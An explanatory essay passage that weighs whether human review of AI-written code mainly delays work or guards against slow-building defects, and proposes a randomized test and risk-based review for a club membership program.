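This evidence could mean that human review is mainly a delay that better tools will remove. At the company that doubled its output, half of the pull requests were approved without comment even before AI took over, so many human reviews may have caught little. An AI reviewer can read every change within minutes. The company moved most of its reviews to AI, and neither reverts nor follow-up repairs suggest a sudden drop in quality.

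The other reading is that review kept defects down and the damage will appear later. Bodkin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more participation in reviews was linked to fewer defects after release. Review also teaches people how the code works. If nobody has read the part of "members" that calculates fees, the club may not notice a mistake for months, and whoever has to repair it will first have to learn how that code works.

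Both readings could be true. The company's review queue was clearly a bottleneck, with the slowest careful reviews taking three days or more. It is harder to tell whether the queue was also a safeguard, because the available measures would miss the slow damage that the second reading predicts, and the surveys can't settle the question either. The first reading also depends on how many bugs AI reviewers catch, which He and colleagues say researchers have only begun to study.

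A company could test whether AI-written code still needs careful human review. Every change would get an automated review, and a random half would also get a careful human one. After a year, the company would compare the two halves for bugs, outages and the time engineers spent repairing them. If the halves did equally well, it could stop paying people to read most changes. It should also have engineers explain some of the code from each half without AI's help, as Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI developers, because a loss of understanding might not cause a failure within the year.

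Until someone runs such a test, a company can review some changes more closely than others. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. For example, the maintainers of "members" might let an agent correct the help pages unsupervised but have a person read any change that affects fees or backups.
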